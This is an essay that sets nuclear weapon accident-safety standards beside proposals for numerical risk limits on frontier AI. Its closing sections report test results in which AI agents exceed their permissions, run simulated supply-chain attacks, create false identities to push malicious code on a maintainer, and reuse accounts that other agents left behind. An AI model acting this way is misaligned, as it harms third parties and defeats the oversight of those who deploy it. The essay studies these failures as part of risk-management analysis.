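Human error is the largest gap in the Walske criteria if the 1957 analysts' guess is right. They thought it was about ten times as likely as component failure to cause a nuclear accident, though they admitted knowing very little about it. The Walske criteria cover component malfunctions. If a crew's mistake causes a crash, the accident limit applies to what the weapon does next, but neither limit covers a person mistakenly sending the weapon a genuine arming signal. The 1957 analysts had a fair reason for separating human error from component failure, since weapon designers cannot be responsible for causes they barely understand and do not control. But they also set an overall goal that included human error, and Walske's wording has no equivalent.

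The limits also don't cover an attack ordered in error. If a president ordered an attack because of a false warning, the weapons would receive their proper signals and detonate, and this would not violate the standard. Hellman applied the disaster method to the larger danger of nuclear war. If a nuclear war killed 100 million Americans, and the acceptable average was 500 deaths a year, the risk of war would have to be below one in 200,000 per year. His preliminary estimate of the actual risk was at least 100 times higher. Both numbers are rough, and Hellman does not endorse the method, but judging by them, accidental detonation may be a small part of the total danger from nuclear weapons.

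Deliberate unauthorised use has its own safety standard, which requires "positive measures" to prevent it but sets no numerical limit. The Department of Defense examines it in a separate analysis. The numerical limits also exclude the scattering of plutonium, because it involves no nuclear yield. At Palomares, the high explosive in two bombs went off when they hit the ground. Both bombs would count as successes under the one-point safety limit, even though the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

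### Public tolerance or official judgment

Officials chose these numbers. The 1955 study came closest to deriving a limit from what the public tolerates, but it relied on what Americans had survived, which is different from what they had agreed to. Analysts in 1957 then adjusted any results that looked too risky or too hard on the military. Stevens's account of the 1967 discussions does not mention natural disasters. Walske and a handful of engineers asked what total would be politically acceptable and worked backwards from it.

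The choice had some basis, since multiplying by the size of the stockpile let the group reject a number that was plainly too high. It also suited the laboratories. Sandia's engineers said they had been aiming for one in a million for accidents all along, and Walske wrote in his covering letter that he expected the standards to add nothing to development time or cost. He may have been too optimistic, because showing that a weapon meets a limit is much harder than setting one. Stevens is also the main source for how the group reached its figures, and he was writing more than thirty years later. He notes that nobody recorded what Sandia's managers thought of the criteria when they discussed them in early 1968.

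Soon afterwards Stevens tried instead to start from what the public might accept. He was considering a device that would deliberately destroy a weapon in a severe accident, or if someone tried to bypass its controls. This would have prevented a nuclear explosion but scattered plutonium. He set up a small group to find out what risk of this the public might tolerate in return for better safety and control. The group concluded that any numerical goal would have to be so strict that weapon designers could not accept the constraints. It found deliberate unauthorised acts especially hard to address, and the work stopped.

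## How designers support odds they cannot test

From 1968, weapon designers had to keep the chance of an accidental detonation to at most one in a million per accident, but they had no way to show that a weapon met this limit. Engineers normally measure a failure rate by testing many copies of a device and counting how many fail. Measuring a rate this low would take more weapons than the United States has ever owned at one time.

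### Three million clean crashes

Suppose engineers crash n weapons, with the nuclear material removed, and find each time that the weapon would not have detonated. If the true chance of failure in a crash is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The engineers can be 95% confident that p is no higher than the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3 / n

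The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Supporting a claim of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of one in a million takes 3 million. If one trial fails, the one-in-a-million claim requires about 4.7 million trials.

Every trial destroys a weapon. If the United States had crashed all of the roughly 30,000 weapons it had in 1968 without one failure, the result would have supported an upper limit of only one in 10,000 on the chance of failure. Wolfgang writes that directly verifying odds of one in a million for a single part would take tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, far more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Even that many would be too few by the rule of three.

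The accident record is even weaker evidence. None of the 32 official accidents caused a nuclear explosion, so by the same rule the chance of one per accident is probably below about 9%. That estimate treats the accidents as alike, but some of the weapons had no nuclear core in them. According to Weaver, Sandia's safety engineers concluded in the late 1960s that too few weapons had been in accidents for any meaningful calculation.

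More money for testing would not solve the whole problem. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) argues that it is impossible to "test-in" safety, partly because engineers lack facilities that can reproduce the specified accidents and partly because nobody knows every accident that could happen. Even three million tests in identical fuel fires would provide little evidence about how a weapon behaves when it is crushed and then burned.

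### The same limit in software

Engineers who build aircraft computers faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

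Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about one in 360 trillion inputs. If the program kept improving at the same pace, its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and they would have to run it for about 340,000 years to find the last one.

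Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an engineer should believe after a long run without failures. If the engineer starts with no opinion and the program has run cleanly for T hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must therefore have believed, before the test began, that the program would last close to that long. Littlewood and Strigini add that such a belief needs a scientific foundation. A good record with a particular design method gives it little support. If the engineer again starts with no opinion and the method has produced ten successful systems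 out of ten, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is only 11 in 12.

Computers have since become much faster, and engineers can run far more tests on simulated hardware. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. More tests reduce statistical uncertainty, but other doubts take its place, such as whether the test equipment reliably recognises wrong answers. They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical ceiling from the earlier paper, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its builders can collect.

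### Accidents and burned circuit boards

Before the late 1960s, designers mostly relied on assumptions about how a weapon would behave in an accident. Donnell gives two examples, neither of which had a technical basis. Designers assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two hydrogen bombs on board. One bomb fell freely and broke apart on the ground. The other's parachute opened, and it landed with little damage. The break-up and the fall had damaged or operated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a ready/safe switch, was still set to "safe", so the firing signal could not reach the explosives. In a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes, the Sandia engineer Parker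 Jones called it a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones also knew of several weapons that had flown with this switch in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error.

The mechanisms had design weaknesses that better manufacturing alone would not have fixed. Devices that respond to motion cannot easily distinguish an accidental fall from a deliberate drop. On many weapons, a small motor turned the ready/safe switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, and that voltage could come from the crew or from a loose wire in a wrecked bomber.

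At Bunker Hill air base in December 1964, jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push a B-58 bomber off an icy taxiway. The plane struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. Wolfgang points out that the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

Two more accidents occurred during the airborne alert, when the Air Force kept loaded bombers in the air around the clock. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. Two of the bombs scattered plutonium on impact, and searchers took until April to recover another from the sea. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland (seven miles from the runway in Weaver's account, 11 in Wolfgang's), and fire destroyed its four bombs. The cleanup took four months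 and produced 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Air Force ended the alert the day after the crash.

No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, but Sandia's new safety group did not treat this as proof that the weapons were safe. Stan Spray, a supervisor at the laboratory, led a study of how components behave in abnormal environments, and the results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and connected points that were supposed to stay apart. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray current could force a switch closed. Electricity already in the weapon could then reach the circuits that charge the firing system.

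The group put the charred parts on display in what became known as the "burned board room" and took Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials through it. The tests showed that nobody could predict how ordinary components would fail, though they gave no way to calculate a probability. Since a one-in-a-million claim could not be based on such components, the engineers decided to build safety from parts that fail predictably. Within two years they had worked out ENDS.

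### How ENDS works

A modern weapon detonates only if electrical energy reaches its firing parts, so designers begin by keeping that energy out, which is called isolation. They enclose the parts in a metal barrier and call the space inside it the exclusion region. The barrier acts as a Faraday cage, a closed conducting shell that carries a current such as lightning around its contents. Donnell notes that every barrier leaks a little, so designers must also work out which kinds of energy could fire the weapon and how much of each they can allow through.

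The barrier needs an opening because the weapon cannot work unless a genuine arming signal gets in. A strong link normally closes this opening. It is a switch built to withstand shock, heat and high voltage.

The signal that opens the strong link must be one that an accident will almost certainly not produce, a requirement designers call incompatibility. A steady 28 volts is a poor choice because it is present throughout a bomber, and Wolfgang gives 440-volt three-phase power, a common commercial supply, as another signal to avoid. The strong link responds instead to a unique signal, a complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses. A hypothetical pattern of 20 pulses, each long or short, would be one of about a million possibilities.

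Besides having many possible patterns, a strong link locks permanently after a wrong one, so a stray source has only one chance to produce the right pattern. With an ordinary lock, a flickering short circuit could run through thousands of patterns and might eventually hit the right one. Engineers also compare each pattern with the signals that lightning, static electricity and similar sources produce, since these are not random. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the resulting chance of accidental activation is far below one in a million.

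Each firing system has two strong links. One opens when a person enters a pattern that shows human intent. The other opens when a sensing device supplies a pattern after sensing that the weapon is following its expected path, such as a missile warhead's flight out of the atmosphere and back. A crew member's mistake and an accidental fall would therefore each open at most one link.

No switch or barrier survives every fire. Burning jet fuel or rocket propellant can weaken even exotic alloys, which might let energy through. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. It may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier and strong links fail. Once it has melted, the weapon cannot detonate even if every switch is closed. This is called inoperability. The change must be irreversible, because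 a part that recovered as it cooled would leave the weapon able to detonate inside a damaged barrier.

Wolfgang describes the weak and strong links as being in a "thermal race" and compares them to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The weak link must always lose its function first. Designers try to place the links together, because a weak link in a cool corner could outlast strong links that the flames had reached. The weak link must also survive decades of ordinary handling, since a weapon whose weak link has failed is a dud.

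Wolfgang works through three situations for a simplified warhead with an ordinary safety switch, two strong links and a weak link. Each switch has at most a one in 1,000 chance of letting a signal through when it should not.

| Situation | What has stopped protecting the weapon | What keeps it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and transport | Nothing | Three switches, together one in a billion |
| Accident with a fallen power line | The ordinary switch | Two strong links, together one in a million |
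| Fallen power line and a fuel fire | The ordinary switch, and in time both strong links | The weak link, which has already melted |

### When the odds do not multiply

The figures in the first two rows depend on the fourth principle, independence. Designers cannot build or verify a switch that fails only once in a million accidents, but they can build and verify one that fails once in a thousand. They put two such switches in series and multiply the odds to reach one in a million. The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one switch does not make the failure of the other more likely. Suppose that 10% of each switch's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a faulty batch of material. The chance of a shared failure is then 10% of one in a thousand, or one in 10,000. Separate failures of both switches add only about 0.8 in a million, so the pair is about a hundred times more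 likely to fail than the calculated one in a million.

The next table extends this example, assuming that a shared cause always defeats every switch.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two switches | Three switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 10% of failures shared, a third switch adds almost nothing. To stay close to one in a million with two switches, designers have to keep the shared portion well below one failure in a thousand. At Goldsboro, one event defeated three of the four mechanisms, so an engineer who had multiplied the failure rates of all four would have greatly underestimated the risk.

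Testing cannot settle whether two safeguards are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagined a system in which several versions of the same program, written by separate teams, vote on each answer. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and that joint failures happened about once in 10 billion hours, a rate 1,000 times too low.

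John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran an experiment of this kind with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found many more coincident errors than independence would predict. They could see this pattern because the programs failed often enough. Butler and Finelli argue that such experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable systems but can never confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

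Littlewood and Strigini explain why separate teams are not enough. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. For a weapon, a severe crash is probably the equivalent of a hard input. An accident violent enough to break one strong link is more likely than an average accident to break its neighbour, even if the two links have different mechanisms and patterns.

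Hardware does have one advantage. Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent in components with separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding, although nobody can prove it. They do not make the same assumption about design flaws, in hardware or software. Two well-separated strong links might still have the same flaw because of a mistake in the drawings or a designer's wrong belief about how an alloy behaves.

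Extra safeguards can also interfere with one another. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan cites Scott Sagan's finding that unplanned interactions between redundant safety components may cause all of them to fail. She adds that some connections between components are so subtle that they may show up only when something severe happens to the whole system.

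The weak link is ENDS's best answer to this problem. A fire is a common cause that can defeat both strong links, so adding a third would do little good. But the same heat destroys the weak link first. The designer wants these failures to be connected, because the hotter the fire, the more certain it is that the weapon has already been disabled.

### Known physics in place of counted successes

Sandia calls the result assured safety. Donnell defines it as keeping energy that could fire the weapon away from its critical parts until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. As long as the weak link always fails before the strong links and the barrier, designers do not have to know how hot a particular fire will be or how long it will burn. They base this order of failure on what Donnell calls the first principles of physics and chemistry, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity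 and tensile strength.

This is the scientific foundation that Littlewood and Strigini asked for, and it is much easier to provide for a physical device than for a complicated program. They point out that engineers can design a physical structure to withstand more stress than it will meet, because its behaviour usually changes smoothly as the stress increases. A bracket that holds a thousand kilograms will normally hold eight hundred, but a program that handles the number 1,000 correctly may still fail on 800, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of any one thing.

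Designers still use tests, but for other purposes. An engineer can melt many samples of a weak link's material at modest cost and measure how much the melting temperature varies. If the strong link fails only at a far higher temperature, that gap supports the claim more strongly than a count of undamaged weapons could. The laboratories also build computer models of how heat, force and electricity move through a component, a subsystem and the whole weapon. According to Weaver, they use physical tests at all three levels to calibrate and check the models, and to study complicated accidents that they cannot model accurately.

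A simulation model is most trustworthy near the conditions in which someone has tested it, and the worst accidents may lie well outside them. ENDS reduces the dependence on models by using passive parts whose failure is easy to understand. For the same purpose, Donnell adds that designers should use as few safety-critical features as they can while covering every hazard, and that they must be able to demonstrate safety without an exact description of the accident.

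The safety argument also depends on manufacturing, because testing whether a finished part would survive an accident often destroys it. Parts tested this way can't go into the stockpile. Donnell describes special markings for safety-critical features, strict control of design changes, extra checks on materials and processes, and sampling of weapons throughout their service life. Engineers find the single faults that deserve the most attention by using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a possible detonation back through the failures that could cause it.

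The designers then have to prove that the design is safe, while reviewers inside and outside their organisation challenge them. Donnell concedes that some part of a design always falls short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies. The official numbers therefore contain a good deal of engineering judgment. Morgan Sparks, then Sandia's president, wrote in 1977 that the aim was a "vanishingly small risk" of nuclear detonation. The evidence may support that phrase better than it supports an exact figure of one in a million.

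### Accidents nobody foresaw

Weaver's claim that a properly built ENDS weapon meets the Walske limits in any type of accident seems too strong. A weak link protects against the kinds of damage that reliably disable it, and Weaver reports that a typical weapon has at least one for heat, while weak links for impact or crushing are "encouraged". In other accidents, the weapon depends more on its barriers and strong links, and on their independence.

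Rowan quotes a 2014 Department of Defense manual that shows some of the same caution, acknowledging that credible combinations of abnormal environments may not have been tested extensively. Analysts also cannot assign probabilities to scenarios nobody has thought of, and Rowan reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs worries about situations that analysts "weren't clever enough" to put in their models.

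A 2008 fire at F. E. Warren Air Force Base shows how odd such a scenario can be. A maintenance crew entered a Minuteman missile silo to check a faulty sensor and found that a fire five days earlier had gone unnoticed. A power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case containing ammunition, and a large amount of duct tape on the missile's cables had all contributed. The warhead and most of the missile were undamaged. An analyst would probably not have listed that sequence in advance, which is a good argument for designing to general principles, as ENDS does, instead of to a list of accidents.

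Arguments from physics also depend on staff who understand them, and that understanding can be lost. Weaver reports that the laboratories designed no new weapons between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, when work began on modernising the W76 missile warhead. Many experienced people left in that time, and the new engineers had to find out why their predecessors had made particular safety choices.

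### Human error

Human behavior is harder to predict than the behavior of materials. A review that Rowan cites estimates that errors and other human factors contributed to between 70% and 90% of past accidents in complex fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power. The weapon laboratories include estimates of human error during manufacture, assembly and testing when they assess a warhead, but Rowan could not establish that they do the same for weapons in military custody.

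The estimates can be flimsy. Rowan gives the example of a safety analyst, Niles Welch, who estimated the chance that a navy operator would press a power button before some connections were properly in place. Welch put it at one in a million because the operator was well trained, but offered no evidence for that number. To support it by counting, he would have needed 3 million correct presses in a row. Newer methods are meant to account for fatigue, time pressure and poor training, but researchers have not yet checked many of them against real data.

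In 2007, Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. For over 36 hours, the weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for. The mistake would not have disabled any strong link or weak link, but if the aircraft had crashed, its crew would not have known to start the emergency procedures for a nuclear accident. ENDS can limit what happens to a weapon after a mistake, but it does little to make mistakes less likely.

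### A safe system or a lucky one

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the human problem further by testing two theories of dangerous organisations against the history of American nuclear close calls. The more optimistic theory holds that good design and management can make such organisations very safe. Normal accidents theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable where parts can fail together in unexpected ways and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. According to Rowan's summary of the book, Sagan found that normal accidents theory fitted the American record better. He also thought that strict discipline, isolation and loyalty could lead military units to hide safety problems.

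On this view, luck may be a large part of why there has been no accidental nuclear detonation. Even if each of the 32 official accidents had carried a 2% chance of a nuclear explosion, 20,000 times Walske's limit, the country would have had a slightly better than even chance of getting through all of them without one.

Sagan's argument is stronger against the organisation than against a modern warhead. Many of the close calls involved false warnings, bomber operations and weapons without ENDS. A weak link does not depend on a crew's discipline, and because it works by melting, other parts have little to interfere with. Luck is also not the only explanation for why the false warnings came to nothing, since in every case so far, as Rowan points out, people declined to launch, sometimes against their instructions. That is reassuring about those individuals, but nobody can reliably estimate how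 likely the next officer is to do the same.

Specialists at a 2012 workshop that Weaver cites seem to have made a similar distinction. Most were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads. They worried more about cost, command and control, and new security threats, especially cyberattacks.

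## Numerical risk limits for frontier AI

Walske's accident limit was hard to verify, but its meaning was clear. It specified a forbidden event (a nuclear yield), a unit of exposure (one weapon in one accident) and a condition (the weapon had not yet received its arming signal). A limit for an AI model would need the same three parts, and each is harder to define.

### Event, unit and conditions

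Investigators must be able to tell afterwards whether the forbidden event happened. This is easy for a nuclear explosion but much harder for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to build, because investigators would have to show that the attackers used the model and would have failed without it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, avoid this problem by setting limits on the increase in risk. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Checking this promise requires estimating the likelihood both with and without the model.

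A limit could instead cover a smaller event that testers can count, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer its user never authorised it to access. But most such breaches do little harm, and nobody knows how many minor breaches there would be for each catastrophic one.

The unit of exposure matters even more for AI than it did for Walske, because people use AI models so often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry has 50 models, which together answer 2 billion queries and carry out 10 million agent tasks a day. "One in a million" could mean any of the following.

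| One in a million per | Forbidden events allowed |
|---|---|
| Query | 730,000 a year |
| Agent task | 3,650 a year |
| Model per year | One every 20,000 years |
| Industry per year | One every million years |

A per-query limit would have to be about one in 730 quadrillion to match the last row. A limit based on public queries would also exclude models that companies run internally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in its *Incident Report* that agents with privileged access in internal research can also cause harm.

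The conditions would have to cover whether the safeguards are on, which tools the model has, what instructions it receives and whether someone is trying to misuse it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They say methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on how someone prompts it and what other software it can access.

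### Capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base the thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but companies have mostly used abilities.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues distinguish it from a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

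OpenAI applied a capability threshold when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. It investigated whether the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks, and concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards then had to cover both people misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised action. For misuse, the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" certain kinds of attack.

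The word "robustly" doesn't specify a probability. The capability threshold is like a rule that requires safety switches on every bomb above a certain yield but sets no numerical limit on how often the switches may fail. Two companies could add safeguards at the same capability level and accept very different risks.

At the end of 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap to a full score without new science.

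All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition outsiders could measure. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry's standards slip together. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

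The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its document describes. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, an outsider can't tell whether a company has exceeded its own limit without knowing what the limit is.

### Proposals for explicit limits

A risk threshold directly sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Koessler and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power, shown here beside Walske's limit for accidents.

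| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million per weapon per accident |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |

The numbers are not directly comparable, because the events and units differ. But each row gives an engineer a definite target.

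A company can use such a limit directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing it with the limit before deciding whether to train or release the model. It can also use the limit to set its capability thresholds, and then base those decisions on the thresholds.

To illustrate the indirect method, suppose a company will accept an added risk of one in 1,000 per year of a successful attack of a certain kind. It estimates that five groups a year attempt one and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The model may then raise each group's chance to 0.12%, an increase of 0.02 percentage points, since 5 × 0.0002 is 0.001. If safeguards block 90% of the help, the model could add 0.2 points without them. The company would set its capability threshold at the level of ability that corresponds to that 0.2-point increase.

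The result depends on every estimate used to calculate it. If 50 groups are trying instead of the estimated five, the same capability threshold allows ten times the intended risk, and the company could not easily find out.

For this reason Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without dictating them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They still see advantages in writing down a risk threshold, which would make it harder for a company to learn how large a risk is and only then decide that it is acceptable. But a company with a strict limit and a product to sell has a reason to produce a low estimate. The safety analyst who, with no evidence, put a navy operator's chance of error at one in a million shows how easily that can happen.

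In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend adding a margin of safety to account for uncertainty. For example, if analysts thought a risk lay between one in 100 and one in 100,000, a cautious company would act as if it were one in 100. They also ask developers to compare a model's effect with a suitable base case to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds set soon, in consultation with people outside the industry.

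However, their definition of intolerable risk includes not only mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks but also discrimination, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms. These are serious harms, but many build up gradually through many products, so it would be hard to say when one had occurred or which model had caused it. A Walske-style limit probably suits only the sudden, identifiable disasters on their list.

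Another proposal adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which reactor engineers use to trace a disaster back through chains of smaller failures and estimate the probability of each. Ziosi and colleagues credit Wisakanto and others (2025) with systematic methods of this kind for identifying and analysing AI risks, drawn from nuclear power and aviation. The approach makes assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute one link in the chain without rejecting the whole estimate. But while reactor analysts can often look up how frequently a type of pump or valve has failed, a newly released AI model has no comparable record. The links in the chain also may not be independent.

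Ziosi and colleagues review the unsolved problems of AI risk management but do not choose among these proposals. They sort the problems into those that lack a scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but have not done it. The missing numbers seem to belong in more than one group. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is a scientific problem, but a company does not need to solve it to state how much risk it would accept.

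### Who chooses the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers have replaced society's risk tolerance with their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should only estimate risk, and that how much risk to accept is a matter of public values. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision too.

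Starr was willing to suggest numbers. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people per year, about the level of risk that people accept in daily life. His design target was one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimum risk from natural hazards. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people per year, which is ten times higher, so even a pioneer's limit needs checking for its units.)

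No government or international body has agreed on an equivalent numerical risk limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that industry laboratories and AI safety organisations have filled the gap, using an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify accepting more danger now. Their main concern is military use, where they think this reasoning leads to systems that would fail established safety standards. They also reject average human performance as a benchmark, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people.

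Good evidence supports the central claim. Stelling and colleagues found companies measuring risk against their competitors, and OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra largely by comparing the model with its predecessor. The law can reinforce the problem. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Because each company writes its own framework, it can reduce its risk of a fine by making vague promises instead of precise ones.

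Their history is less convincing on nuclear weapons. Walske and a few engineers set the limits for accidental detonation without public involvement, yet they describe American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation. The weapons case does support a narrower point. Walske was a government official, and the laboratories had to meet his limits and could not loosen them to make a deadline.

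Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, but they question whether numbers would mean much yet because current estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range. If the true risk could be a thousand times higher or lower than the estimate, a company can pass or fail the same limit depending on its assumptions.

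This reply is a good reason not to base a release decision on a number alone. It does not explain why the company should choose how much risk to tolerate, which is a question of values that better estimates would not settle. Walske set his limit of one in a million before anyone could measure a probability that small, and it still gave the designers of ENDS a useful target. AI developers have no equivalent of a weak link, so under a strict limit they might only find that they cannot show their models to be safe. The value of that result would depend on whether a government is prepared to act on it.

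### One model, four failure rates

Testers do have numbers for less serious failures, and some are high. In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which models worked on a security task and could attack software outside the task's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The simulations involved no real systems, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

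In an earlier set of runs, in July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total, again with the filters off but with live internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created false identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

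These figures depend heavily on what testers count as a failure. Four tests of GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a different rate. The first row below is from OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permissions, and the second is from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which reported AISI's findings on cheating.

| What counted as a failure | Tester | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding its permissions on a difficult or impossible task | OpenAI | 48% |
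| Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete a cybersecurity test | AISI | 12.6% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% |
| Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | AISI | 1 run in 35, or 2.9% |

Which model appears safer depends on the test. Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's test, at 0%, but much worse in AISI's simulations. Socket, a software security company, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be correct, since the tasks differed, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge the model.

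Small changes in the wording of instructions can also change a model's failure rate. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%) under AISI's original instructions. The same model did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%) when AISI made it explicit that anything not on a list was out of scope. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, so whether an attack was unauthorised depended partly on how one reads that reply.

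### From test runs to deployed risk

Astra's 29.2% is almost 300,000 times Walske's accident limit, but this ratio is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A simulated attack on a software project is far less serious than a nuclear explosion. Testing a model with its filters off is also like testing a warhead with some of its safety switches bypassed. It is a sensible way to study the remaining parts, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole weapon.

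The rate does show how reliable the other safeguards would have to be. If a developer wanted to keep completed attacks to one in a million under the same conditions, its filters and monitoring could miss no more than one attack in 292,000. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden malicious instructions in one of OpenAI's own tests, failing about once in 480 attempts. That test measured the model's own resistance and not the filters, so it gives only a sense of scale.

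Mythos 5 took part in 43 of AISI's live-internet runs and acted without permission in nine, or about 21%. If the runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 36%. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material that it had left behind. One run could therefore cause a failure in another, so this range is too narrow.

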